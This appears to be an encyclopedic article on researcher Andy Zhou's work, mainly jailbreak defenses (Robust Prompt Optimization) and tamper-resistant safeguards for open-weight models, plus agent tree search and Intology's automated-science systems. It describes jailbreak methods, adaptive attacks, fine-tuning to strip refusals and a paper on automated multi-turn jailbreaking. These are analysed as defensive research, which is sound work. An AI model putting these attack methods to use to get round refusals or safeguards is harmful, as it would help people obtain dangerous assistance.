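# Andy Zhou on tamper-resistant safeguards and robust refusal in language models

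## Andy Zhou's career and research, from Lapis Labs to Intology

Andy Zhou is a machine learning researcher who works on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on software agents that use those models to carry out tasks. He studied at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he co-founded the student research group Lapis Labs. He later co-founded Intology, a startup working to automate scientific research. In *Robust Prompt Optimization* (2024), he and his coauthors argue that developers can harden a model's refusals by optimizing a short piece of text and adding it to every prompt. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), he and a group of coauthors argue that developers can train safeguards into a model they give away so that the safeguards survive later retraining.

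Zhou is easy to confuse with Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University, who led a well-known 2023 paper on automated attacks against chatbots. Both men co-wrote the tamper-resistance paper, which adds to the confusion.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and open weights

Developers teach chat models to decline harmful requests, mostly by showing them such requests paired with refusals and by rewarding refusals later in training. This refusal training changes a model's behavior but removes little of the information it learned earlier, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can often still get that information. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfills under attack, so a lower rate indicates a safer model.

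A fine-tuning attack changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and a little further training on examples of compliance can stop it from refusing. Some developers now try this on their own models before release. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 468* how the startup Thinking Machines fine-tuned its open-weight model Inkling to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no help with weapons and hacking tasks beyond what existing open-weight models offered.

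A defense in the prompt works only while the defender controls the prompt. A company that serves a model over the internet can add protective text around every user's message, and the user cannot remove it. But someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave that text out without needing a jailbreak, so a defense for open-weight models has to be built into the weights.

### Illinois and Lapis Labs

According to his homepage in May 2024, Zhou was in a combined bachelor's and master's program, advised by the computer scientist Bo Li. His early papers were mostly about images. Two from 2023 addressed a common weakness of image classifiers, which become less accurate when pictures look different from the training set, for example when a classifier trained on photographs is given drawings. Both papers used CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with captions, as a teacher for a smaller classifier.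 One drew on CLIP's representations of text. The other used CLIP's gradients, which show how a change to an image would change the model's output, to generate varied training images for the smaller classifier. Zhou described the resulting ResNet34 and ResNet50, two common sizes of image classifier, as the most robust of their kind on unfamiliar data.

In the second of these image papers, the defender generates difficult cases during training and optimizes against them. Both of Zhou's later defenses for language models have the same structure, but the difficult cases are jailbreaks or hostile fine-tuning instead of images.

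Zhou soon moved to language research. In March 2024 a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models accepted three papers with Zhou as an author. One was the prompt defense. Another, *GUARD*, generated jailbreaks from written safety guidelines to test whether models followed them. The third, *Towards Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, described the problem of reliably removing unwanted knowledge from a model. All five of its authors (Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi, Zhou, Mantas Mazeika and Li) later worked on the tamper-resistance paper. Zhou also contributed to a video benchmark for Parkinson's disease and to work on federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data.

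Much of this work came out of a student club. Adams (2024), in *Illinois CS students lead their own research at Lapis Labs*, reports that Zhou and a fellow student, Ron Arel, started AI@UIUC for people with little background in machine learning, who worked on projects with existing tools. As interest in research grew, the founders set up dedicated research cohorts. After the first few papers and a trip to Hawaii to present some of them, they made the research team a separate group with its own name, partly because several university labs had names similar to the old one. Arel said they did all this because more students wanted research experience than the established labs had places for.

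By August 2024 Lapis Labs had published 14 papers, including *FIRST*, a collaboration with IBM Research on a faster way for language models to rank search results. The lab worked mostly remotely, over Slack, and all its members met every two weeks. Zhou, who called himself head of research, wanted to recruit undergraduates from other universities. He told Adams that Stanford and Harvard had AI clubs too, but "those clubs typically don't publish".

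The newest paper on the August 2024 list was about tamper resistance. Tamirisa led the project and Zhou was one of many authors, which matters to anyone reading the paper as Zhou's view. Work began in 2023, and a promising result in March 2024 attracted more senior researchers who helped scale up the experiments. Collaborators came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and from UCLA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

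The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024, is the benchmark used in much of the later debate about tampering. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge without giving dangerous instructions, on the theory that a model that does well on them probably knows the hazardous material too. The paper also used the benchmark to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Ideally, unlearning lowers the WMDP score toward 25% and leaves scores on ordinary subjects unchanged.

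Members of Lapis Labs contributed to the WMDP benchmark, and the group then built on it. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI led the project, a large collaboration whose dozens of authors included Tamirisa. Zhou's own publication list from two months later does not include it. *Lapis Labs*, a page from NCSA, the supercomputing center at Illinois, overstates the group's role by presenting the benchmark as its own work.

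### Language Agent Tree Search

Zhou's most widely used early paper, *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, was about capability. He wrote it with Kai Yan, Michal Shlapentokh-Rothman, Haohan Wang and Yu-Xiong Wang, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. By March 2024, before the conference, LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building applications on language models, both had implementations.

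The paper addresses a weakness of earlier agents. A typical agent in 2023 followed a single line of thinking, acting and looking at the result, so an early mistake affected everything that followed. The method, LATS, lets the agent explore several lines and return to the better ones. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs had used for years. Each node of the tree is a state, which consists of the task and all the actions and observations so far. One round of the search has six steps.

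1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the algorithm walks down the tree and at each fork takes the child *s* with the highest value of V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s)). V(s) is the current estimate of how good the state is, N(s) counts the visits to it, N(p) counts the visits to its parent, and *w* sets how much to favor neglected branches.
2. **Expansion.** From the chosen node, the language model proposes several different next actions. The environment (a web page, say, or a code interpreter) returns a result for each one, and each result becomes a new child.
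3. **Evaluation.** The model grades every new child. The method mixes this grade with a measure of agreement, on the reasoning that an action which the model proposes repeatedly is more likely to be right.
4. **Simulation.** The agent continues from the most promising child until the attempt ends in success or failure.
5. **Backpropagation.** The final reward *r* flows back up the path. Each node on it adds one to its visit count N, and its value becomes the running average (V·(N − 1) + r) / N.
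6. **Reflection.** After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. That text goes into the context for later attempts.

The selection formula provides most of the balance between exploring less-visited branches and returning to those with high values. Suppose a parent has nine visits, and one child has a value of 0.6 after eight of them while the other has 0.5 after one. With *w* = 1, their scores are about 1.12 and 1.98, so the search chooses the less-visited child even though its estimated value is lower. As that child gets more visits, its bonus for having few visits shrinks, and the search returns to whichever branch has produced better results.

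None of this changes the model's weights. The improvement comes from using more computation on each problem and from feedback that wouldn't be available in a single pass. The method also needs an environment where the agent can return to an earlier state, which is easy with code but hard once an email has been sent.

The headline result was on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with hidden tests. Each node in the search tree holds a complete program, so the method doesn't need its simulation step, and the reward is the share of tests passed from a set that the model wrote itself. Zhou's homepage lists a score of 94.4% with GPT-4, while the abstract of the ICML version lists 92.7%. The scores may differ only because they count a different total number of problems, since 152 solved problems make 92.7% of 164 and 94.4% of 161, the size of a common variant of the benchmark. In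 the paper's comparison, GPT-4 scored 80.1% without search, and Reflexion, an earlier method that used written reflections but no tree, scored 91.0%. Most of the gain over plain GPT-4 was therefore available without the tree, at least on this benchmark.

Newer models soon came close to LATS's scores without tree search. In June 2024, a month before the conference, Anthropic reported 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below both LATS figures. Leading models now solve nearly all of HumanEval in one attempt, so a high score no longer distinguishes them.

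### Intology and Zochi

Zhou and Arel continued to pursue their interest in agents at a company, Intology. Arel writes on his homepage that automating science and discovery is humanity's greatest mission and that he is working on it at Intology. The company's first system was Zochi, which it calls an "artificial scientist". Zochi takes a research area, reads thousands of papers in it, proposes a method, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a manuscript. Intology says that testing a method usually takes hours and a full paper takes days.

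In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted *Tempest*, a Zochi paper, for the main proceedings of its annual meeting, the leading conference on language processing. Zhou and Arel are the named authors. *Tempest* is about automated jailbreaking over the course of a conversation, and reports that the chat models tested, which are now old, complied with nearly all of the test requests.

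The ACL 2025 main conference accepted 20.3% of submissions, after at least three reviews and a meta-review for each paper (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). Intology reports that *Tempest* received a final meta-review score of 4, which it says put the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. An outside catalog entry, *Zochi (Intology)*, calls the acceptances the strongest claim of external validation among systems of this type.

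Intology's own claim was larger. It called Zochi the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of the highest rank. The same announcement is fairly open about what people did, and the list is worth setting against that adverb:

- People chose the domain, "novel jailbreaking methods".
- They made the figures, formatted citations and fixed small errors in the writing.
- They checked all the results and code over several rounds of internal review.
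- They judged that this paper was worth submitting.
- They dealt with the reviewers and wrote the rebuttal, without the system.

If Intology's description is accurate, "independently" is a defensible word for how Zochi did the research. A PhD student whose supervisor said "find a new jailbreak" and later tidied the charts would still get credit for the idea and the experiments. But the word doesn't fit peer review, because people handled the whole rebuttal, in which authors answer objections before the meta-reviewer weighs the paper. The paper might have been accepted anyway, but nobody tested that. Zochi had also improved on an earlier version, *Siege*, which had already been reviewed at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. And because people picked the paper, its acceptance doesn't show how often Zochi produces work this good.

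The Japanese company Sakana AI ran a comparable experiment with its own system, The AI Scientist. Lu, Lu and colleagues describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). They submitted three generated papers to an ICLR workshop in 2025, after obtaining permission from the conference leadership, the workshop organizers and a university ethics board. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) adds that they could opt out of reviewing such papers. One of the three papers received an average reviewer score of 6.33, above the workshop's threshold. The team then withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed.

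Lu and colleagues at Sakana selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage but submitted the papers unedited, which makes theirs the cleaner experiment. Zochi had more human help with its manuscript, but its acceptance is more impressive because it passed a much more selective review. The workshop Sakana submitted to accepted about 70% of submissions, and Sakana's own researchers judged that none of their three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

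The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (July 2026), a summary of the Sakana work, states that no AI-generated paper has yet met the standard for a main conference. This contradicts Intology's claim. The institute may have overlooked *Tempest*, or it may not count a paper with human figures and a human rebuttal as AI-generated. It does not explain, and an AI system wrote the first draft of the page, so the statement is weak evidence against the claim.

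Peer review depends on reviewers' unpaid work. The 2025 meeting drew 8,360 distinct submissions, which would require more than 25,000 reviews at three per paper. A system that produces a paper every few days could add submissions much faster than anyone can recruit reviewers, and Lu and colleagues list overwhelming peer review among the risks of their own work. Intology addressed this concern in its announcement, saying that it had submitted only one paper, which it thought valuable enough to publish, and had been mindful not to burden the process.

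That answer is reasonable on volume, since reviewing one good paper takes no more work than reviewing any other, but it doesn't address consent. Sakana's reviewers knew what they might be reading and could decline. Intology calls for common standards on authorship and review in its announcement, but doesn't describe a comparable arrangement with the conference. One company's restraint also does little to restrain the next company, which is presumably why Sakana's team wanted rules on disclosure before anyone published such work.

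Intology has since moved from writing papers to improving AI systems directly. In November 2025, Intology (2025) introduced Locus as the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI research and development. It based this claim on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, where it said Locus and the human experts had the same resources. Outside evidence from the following spring was more modest. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the 77 records in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One is credited jointly to Locus and a human, for more efficient code to calculate the training loss. METR rated all four records that involved AI agents as shallow to moderate in depth, but noted that recent human records looked much the same. It could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed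 first, information that was also missing from Zochi's paper.

The company has also published less encouraging results. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, it tested three other coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch, on similar problems and found that they recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made. The agents used most of their computing budget to adjust settings and rarely tried a new algorithm.

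Intology's latest result, on PostTrainBench, is stronger. The benchmark measures how much an AI agent can improve an open-weight model by training it further, within ten hours on one graphics processor. In August 2026 Clark reported that Locus, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7%, against 34.1% for Opus 5 without Intology's software and 41.8% for the more capable Fable 5. The PostTrainBench team verified the scores. On an extended version, with more than 4,000 hours of processor time, Locus reached 51.6% and beat the official human-tuned release of the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

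That last line of work is in tension with Zhou's safety papers. Fine-tuning attacks also work by further training a downloaded model, so an agent that does this well could presumably be used to remove a model's refusals. Clark does not make this connection. If it holds, people will need less and less skill to tamper with models, and a safeguard in the weights would have to withstand attackers with expert help.

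## The case for defending refusals through the prompt

Most early defenses against jailbreaks worked well only on the kind of attack their designers had in mind. A perplexity filter, which rejects input that looks like gibberish, stops attacks that append strings of odd characters but lets a fluent role-playing story through. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) argue that defenders should optimize directly against a realistic attacker, who can try one jailbreak after another until something works. Their method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), produces a short suffix that the company running the model adds after every user's message.

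The idea comes from adversarial training, which Zhou knew from his work on images. Ordinary adversarial training changes the model's weights, but generating enough jailbreaks for that would take too much compute, so this defense changes only the text added to the prompt.

### The objective and the algorithm

For a harmful request x, A(x) is the set of jailbroken versions of x that an attacker could write. Zhou and colleagues define two losses, each a negative log probability, so a lower loss means a more likely reply.

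- L_adv(x̃) = −log p(y* | x̃), where y* is the worst reply, one that complies with the request.
- L_safe(x̃) = −log p(y′ | x̃), where y′ is a refusal.

The attacker picks the version x̃ that makes compliance most likely. The defender then picks the suffix that makes refusal most likely on that version. With *s* for the suffix, which the authors leave implicit, the nested problem is:

minimize over s: L_safe(x̃*, s), where x̃* = argmin over x̃ in A(x) of L_adv(x̃, s)

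The suffix appears in both parts because the attacker can respond to the current defense. Nobody can search every possible jailbreak, so the algorithm uses a small set of known attacks and alternates between attack and defense.

1. Add the current suffix to each harmful training instruction.
2. Every 50 steps, apply each attack in the set to each instruction, and keep the version with the lowest adversarial loss.
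3. For each position in the suffix, use the model's gradients to list the 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that look most likely to lower the safe loss.
4. Try 64 of these replacements at random, measure the exact safe loss over all the instructions, and keep the best.
5. Repeat for 500 steps.

Steps 3 and 4 closely follow Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack from Andy Zou's 2023 paper, which searches for a string that makes a model comply. RPO searches in a similar way for a string that makes the model refuse. Zhou and colleagues found that this took about an eighth as much computation as finding an attack string, presumably because the model already tends to refuse. The search took a few hours on one graphics processor.

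They optimized a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B, using 25 instructions from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, PAIR (in which a second language model writes a jailbreak and refines it after each failure) and hand-written jailbreaks from a public website. They then added the same suffix to the prompts of other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose gradients they couldn't see.

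### Results on two benchmarks

The authors tested the suffix on JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests, and on HarmBench, which has 400. The attack columns show success rates without and with RPO. MT-Bench grades ordinary conversations, and higher is better.

| Model | PAIR on JailbreakBench | Average of six attacks on HarmBench | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 48.0% → 29.6% | 6.57 → 5.96 |
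| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.7% → 3.2% | 6.18 → 6.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 27.2% → 18.5% | 8.32 → 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 19.2% → 15.7% | 9.32 → 9.20 |

The JailbreakBench results are good, especially since the team never tuned the RPO suffix on GPT-4. SmoothLLM, which the team treats as the previous best defense, only reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4 to 25%. But a simpler baseline that puts a few worked examples in the prompt reduced it to 10%. That is four requests away from RPO's result, and the paper has no error bars.

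RPO did badly in one case, against hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna, an older open-weight model with little safety training. The jailbreaks still succeeded 70% of the time, down from 79%, even though RPO had trained on jailbreaks from the same source. Rephrasing the user's message before answering it cut the rate to 15%. The authors suggest that RPO strengthens a tendency to refuse that Vicuna mostly lacks. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why RPO helped Vicuna so much against PAIR.

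The HarmBench improvements are much smaller. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to new attacks (four of the six were absent from training) and new kinds of request, such as copyright infringement. New attacks can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR was in the training set and its success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Nearly two thirds of GPT-4's improvement came from GCG. The average success rate of the other five attacks fell from 18.6% to 17.0%.

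Part of the gap may come from how easy the first test was. *JailbreakBench* (2024) scores defenses using jailbreaks written for the undefended model, so a few extra tokens might disrupt a finely tuned attack without making the model better at refusing. But the HarmBench prompts were also ready-made, so differences in the requests and in how each benchmark judges replies probably matter too.

The suffix seemed to do little harm in ordinary use. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by at most two points, and the authors saw no unnecessary refusals. Some responses mentioned the suffix. For example, one answered a question about cats and then noted a possible typing error at the end of the message. The authors suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages, since strong jailbreaks tend to be long.

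They also ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the suffix and optimizes against it. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Both stayed at 0% on Llama-2, but Llama-2 was a weak test because PAIR and GCG had succeeded against it only 4% and 2% of the time with no defense.

### What the theory supports

Zhou and colleagues also say that optimizing their objective is guaranteed to improve robustness, "even on unseen instructions and attacks". The claims about unseen instructions and unseen attacks need separate checks.

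With probability 1 − δ, the improvement on unseen instructions is at least the improvement on the *n* training instructions minus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 25 instructions and 95% confidence, that term is √(3.0/50), or about 0.24, so RPO would have to improve safety by more than 24 percentage points on its training instructions before the bound guaranteed any improvement on unseen ones. Llama-2, the model used for optimization, probably didn't have 24 points to gain, since the most successful JailbreakBench attack worked on 4% of requests. For a real suffix, the term would be larger than 0.24, because the bound assumes the defense is fixed before the training instructions are drawn, and RPO chooses its suffix by how well it does on them.

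The result for unseen attacks has a more basic problem. Zhou and his coauthors write that RPO may become less effective if the new attacker is stronger than the one in training. But Proposition 3.3 adds a positive term for each instruction on which the new attacker is stronger, so a stronger attacker raises the guaranteed improvement. The proof in the appendix has the same sign, which rules out a simple misprint.

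The error starts in the definition of improvement. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1, and the undefended model scores 0.4 against the training attack and 0.1 against a new, stronger attack. With the defense, the model scores 0.9 against the training attack. The definition gives an improvement of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for the training attack and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the new attack. It leaves out the defended model's score against the new attack, which is the number a defender needs.

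Theorem 3.4 combines both results and adds *n* times the probability that the new attacker is stronger. With 25 instructions and a probability of 0.1, this adds 2.5 to the guaranteed improvement, which can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is therefore wrong as printed, and only experiments support the claim about unseen attacks.

### Later tests of RPO

The first outside test came within months, when Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, ran the released suffix on Llama-2 as a comparison for their own prompt defense. RPO cut the average success rate of six ready-made attacks from 51.5% to 16.8%. Four attacks that took the defense into account succeeded 52.6% of the time on average, the worst result among the four defenses compared.

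Xiong and colleagues measured a 92% success rate for adaptive GCG on the same model where Zhou and colleagues had reported 0%. Scoring could explain some of the gap, because Xiong's team matched keywords, which can count a harmless reply as a success if it contains no refusal. Zhou's team had noticed that adaptive PAIR sometimes drew out such replies. Still, it would be surprising if scoring explained all 92 points. On Starling-7B, a model with weaker safety training, a suffix made for that model lowered the AutoDAN attack's success rate only from 99% to 98%.

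*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested RPO and 11 other defenses against adaptive attackers, and RPO failed almost completely. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the 12, so RPO was typical.

The most recent test used newer models. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), compared 16 defenses. On Llama-3.1-8B, RPO reduced average success over nine attacks from 34% to 10%, although AutoDAN still succeeded 64% of the time. The side effects were much worse than the original paper had suggested:

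- Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8% to 57.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.4% to 16% on Qwen3.5-4B.
- Compliance with plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak at all, rose from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.
- Response time on that model went from about 14 seconds to 150. Twenty extra tokens can't account for this, so the cause is probably the implementation.

The RPO team had released suffixes for Llama-2 and Starling-7B, and part of the problem may be that these suffixes fit newer models poorly. That would still be a practical weakness, because a company would need to optimize and test a new suffix for each model.

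It is also unclear how much the optimization adds. Self-Reminder, a defense that tells the model in plain English to be responsible and avoid harmful content, had a lower average attack success rate than RPO in both comparisons: 6.3% versus 16.8% in Xiong and colleagues' test of ready-made attacks, and 6.4% versus 10% in the later one. Self-Reminder reduced the quality of ordinary answers more than RPO did in the earlier test, but it caused far fewer needless refusals in the later one.

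There is also some evidence against RPO's starting premise, and a varied set of training attacks may matter less than the RPO paper supposes. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) describes a similar defense, developed at about the same time and trained only on GCG. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that this might limit its transfer to other attacks. The defense still kept average attack success to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B across five attacks, four of which were not used in training.

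Safety text in the prompt helps against ready-made jailbreaks. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that two styles of safety prompt raised the share of safe replies under attack by about 15 and 13 points on average. Such text is an extra layer that is easy to add, but the adaptive results are strong evidence against relying on it alone.

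### What deployed systems rely on

Developers of commercial models mostly combine several safeguards. *SoK* (2026) is a second survey of the same type, on robustness against jailbreaks. It lists safety training, pretraining data filtering and guardrails (such as input and output filters) for OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and guardrails and safety training for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the ten models listed, only Mistral's 7B model has a system prompt as its stated safeguard. All ten date from 2023 to 2025, and the developers of two disclosed nothing, so the list is indirect evidence about products in late 2026.

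Training seems to provide most of the protection against ready-made attacks. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models in *PandaGuard* and found attack success below 3% for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o with no added defense. Extra defenses helped small open-weight models more. Mia and colleagues ranked setups on security, usefulness and cost combined, and the one with no added defense placed in the top three for both models.

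Agents are harder to protect this way. When Mia and colleagues attacked an agent's stored memory, Self-Reminder cut harmful final answers from 17.3% to 5.8%, but about 94% of the memory they checked was still unsafe. An agent can act on an unsafe memory before it writes any answer, so a refusal at the end may come too late. Zhou and colleagues had listed agents among the things RPO does not cover.

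### Is text easier to defend than images?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that text jailbreaks may be easier to fix than adversarial attacks on vision models, where small changes to a picture cause a wrong answer. Their evidence is that automated attacks mostly failed against a defense that takes little compute.

The history that Nasr and colleagues give, however, suggests that a score of 0% under GCG partly reflects how weak GCG is. In vision, simple algorithms that need little compute break defenses more reliably than any person could, so surviving them is a serious test. Automated attacks on text are slow, need a lot of compute and tuning, and routinely do worse than skilled people.

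Attackers also have more freedom with text than with images. An attack on an image usually has to leave the picture looking much the same, while in RPO's own threat model the attacker can rewrite anything in the user's message up to the length limit. Automated search did struggle with text in early 2024, as the RPO paper said, but the tools have improved since, partly through work such as Zochi's *Tempest*.

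## The case for open-weight safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Prompt defenses such as RPO don't carry over to open-weight models, which need a safeguard in the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for building one, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model and adjusts the original to make such attacks less effective.

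Zhou is the fourth of the paper's 15 authors, and Tamirisa led the project with Bharathi and Mazeika. Zhou ran the refusal experiments, contributed to the related work section and helped with the figures. He doesn't appear to have published any statement of his own about open-weight models, so it's unclear which parts of the paper's argument he would defend himself. When Adams interviewed the students, Tamirisa explained the paper's aim ("preventing people who were trying to harmfully adapt these models") and Zhou talked about expanding the lab.

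*Toward Robust Unlearning for LLMs*, a workshop paper by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, appeared a few months before the TAR paper. They called existing alignment methods superficial because fine-tuning can undo them entirely, and proposed corrupting the model's representation of a dangerous concept instead. They reported that they could reduce accuracy on chosen topics to chance and prevent fine-tuning from restoring it, while preserving accuracy on other topics. The TAR paper tested this on hazardous subjects and found that general accuracy fell substantially.

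### The argument for durable safeguards

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* starts from how quickly refusals can be removed. In a talk of the same title, Mazeika (2024) gave Llama-2 as an example. Its refusals held up well against jailbreaks, but people removed them with a couple of steps of fine-tuning, he thought within a week of the model's release.

They then argue from tort law, which covers civil claims for harm and obliges developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. In their view, a developer may have fallen short of that duty if malicious users can easily adapt its released model to cause critical harm. They cite no case or statute for this. What counts as reasonable also tends to depend on which precautions are available, so leaving out a safeguard becomes harder to excuse once a workable one exists.

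California legislators were debating the same standard the month the paper came out. Their bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop, and its cosponsors included the CAIS Action Fund, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Amendments that August changed developers' duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The governor vetoed the bill in September, leaving the question to ordinary tort law.

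A durable safeguard would also ease the dual-use dilemma of open weights. Mazeika said that open models spread the gains from AI, limit the concentration of power and let academics do safety research. Zhou's prompt defense is an example of such research, since he and his coauthors needed Llama-2's gradients to optimize their suffix. But terrorist groups can also get a publicly released model. A developer who could permanently remove the dangerous part of a model could publish the rest. This only works if the dangerous part can be separated from the useful part, and in the experiments the separation was incomplete.

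Finally, the authors argue that the problem is tractable, though some researchers had considered it hopeless, and they offer a working example as evidence. Dan Hendrycks, one of the senior authors, posting as Dan H, wrote that the team had "made substantial progress" on it.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model states what the attacker can do and with what resources. Here, the attacker has the weights and can change them in any way, but has limited compute. The authors give 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable budget. They exclude anyone willing to use a significant fraction of the compute used to train the original model, because that attacker could train a model with no safeguards at all. They also exclude jailbreaks.

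The exclusion is sensible, but it leaves a very wide range of attackers who are neither tested nor excluded. Attacks in the published results run for 500 steps, mostly with 64 examples per step. At 256 tokens per example, the length used for one of the biology datasets, that is about 8 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. An attacker could use a thousand times as much data as the tested attacks and still be far below the excluded level.

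The defender has to release a useful model that stays safe after an attack. If the model didn't have to be useful, the problem would be trivial, since the defender could overwrite the weights with noise.

### How TAR trains a model

TAR borrows from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. It uses this approach to find weights that make a model bad at learning one kind of task, such as tasks involving hazardous knowledge.

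1. Apply an ordinary safeguard. The authors train the model so that its internal representation of each token in hazardous text moves toward a fixed random vector, while other text gets normal training.
2. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning, usually on hazardous text. Some attacks begin with harmless text and then switch.
3. Measure the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, using hazardous text held back from the attack. A low loss means that the attack failed. To save compute, the authors take this measurement at several points along a single attack, for example after every fourth step.
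4. Measure the retain loss on the original model, using harmless text. It combines the usual next-token loss with a penalty for moving the model's internal representations away from where they were after step 1.
5. Update the original weights to reduce a weighted sum of both losses, discard the copy and go back to step 2. The authors did this 750 times.

The whole objective is:

minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

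Here θ stands for the weights to be released, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over attacks. The two λ values set how much each loss counts. The paper uses 1 for the retain loss and 4 for the tamper-resistance loss (3 in chemistry).

Step 5 is the difficult one. Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the attacked copy requires differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much compute with billions of weights. TAR instead uses a first-order approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift, θ′ = θ + d, and applies the gradient measured at θ′ directly to θ.

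A model with a single weight, θ = 1, shows the effect. The attacker minimizes ½(θ − 3)², so one step of size 0.5 moves the weight to θ′ = 2. The defender wants the attacked weight near −1 and minimizes ½(θ′ + 1)². At θ′ = 2, this loss is 4.5 and its gradient with respect to θ′ is 3. The gradient with respect to the starting weight θ is only 1.5, because the attacker's step halves any change in θ (θ′ = 0.5θ + 1.5). TAR omits this factor of 0.5 and uses 3. A defender's step of size 0.1 then moves the starting weight from 1 to 0.7. The same attack now moves the weight to 1.85 instead of 2, and the post-attack loss falls from 4.5 to about 4.06.

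The approximation works here because it gets the direction right and only the size wrong. It would be nearly useless against a longer attack, because each attacker's step halves the influence of the starting point. After ten steps, about a thousandth of any change survives, and the weight ends up close to 3 wherever it began. TAR therefore needs a region of the weights, missing from this example, where following the gradient doesn't help the attacker. The experiments suggest that large models have such regions and that the training can find them, at least for some attacks.

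### Why the defender maximizes entropy

The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. The attacker minimizes cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct next token, so an obvious defense is to maximize that loss after the attack. Peter Henderson and colleagues had done this with smaller language models. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back, so the defense did little more than delay the attack slightly.

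Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so maximizing it can make training diverge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker still recovered when the comparison used a capped loss.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reports more success with entropy than with cross-entropy. Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over all possible next tokens, measures how undecided the model is. It is highest when every token is equally likely (about 11.76 for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens). A confidently wrong model can have high cross-entropy but not high entropy. The paper describes the goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value instead of just raising its starting point. With entropy as the loss, the attacker's progress eventually stalled throughout the simulated attack, a result the researchers found by experiment and don't derive.

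The effect lasted longer than the 64 steps used in training. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, while an ordinary unlearning safeguard failed in under 20 steps. Simulating shorter attacks during training produced shorter and lower plateaus in the attacker's loss, so a defender can gain robustness by using more compute. But it takes a lot of compute to protect even a fairly small model against 500-step attacks. Training ran 750 rounds of 64 steps, or 48,000 simulated attack steps, on eight high-end graphics processors.

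### Results on hazardous knowledge

The authors tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24, and ran each attack three times. RMU is an unlearning method published with WMDP. General accuracy is the MMLU score before any attack.

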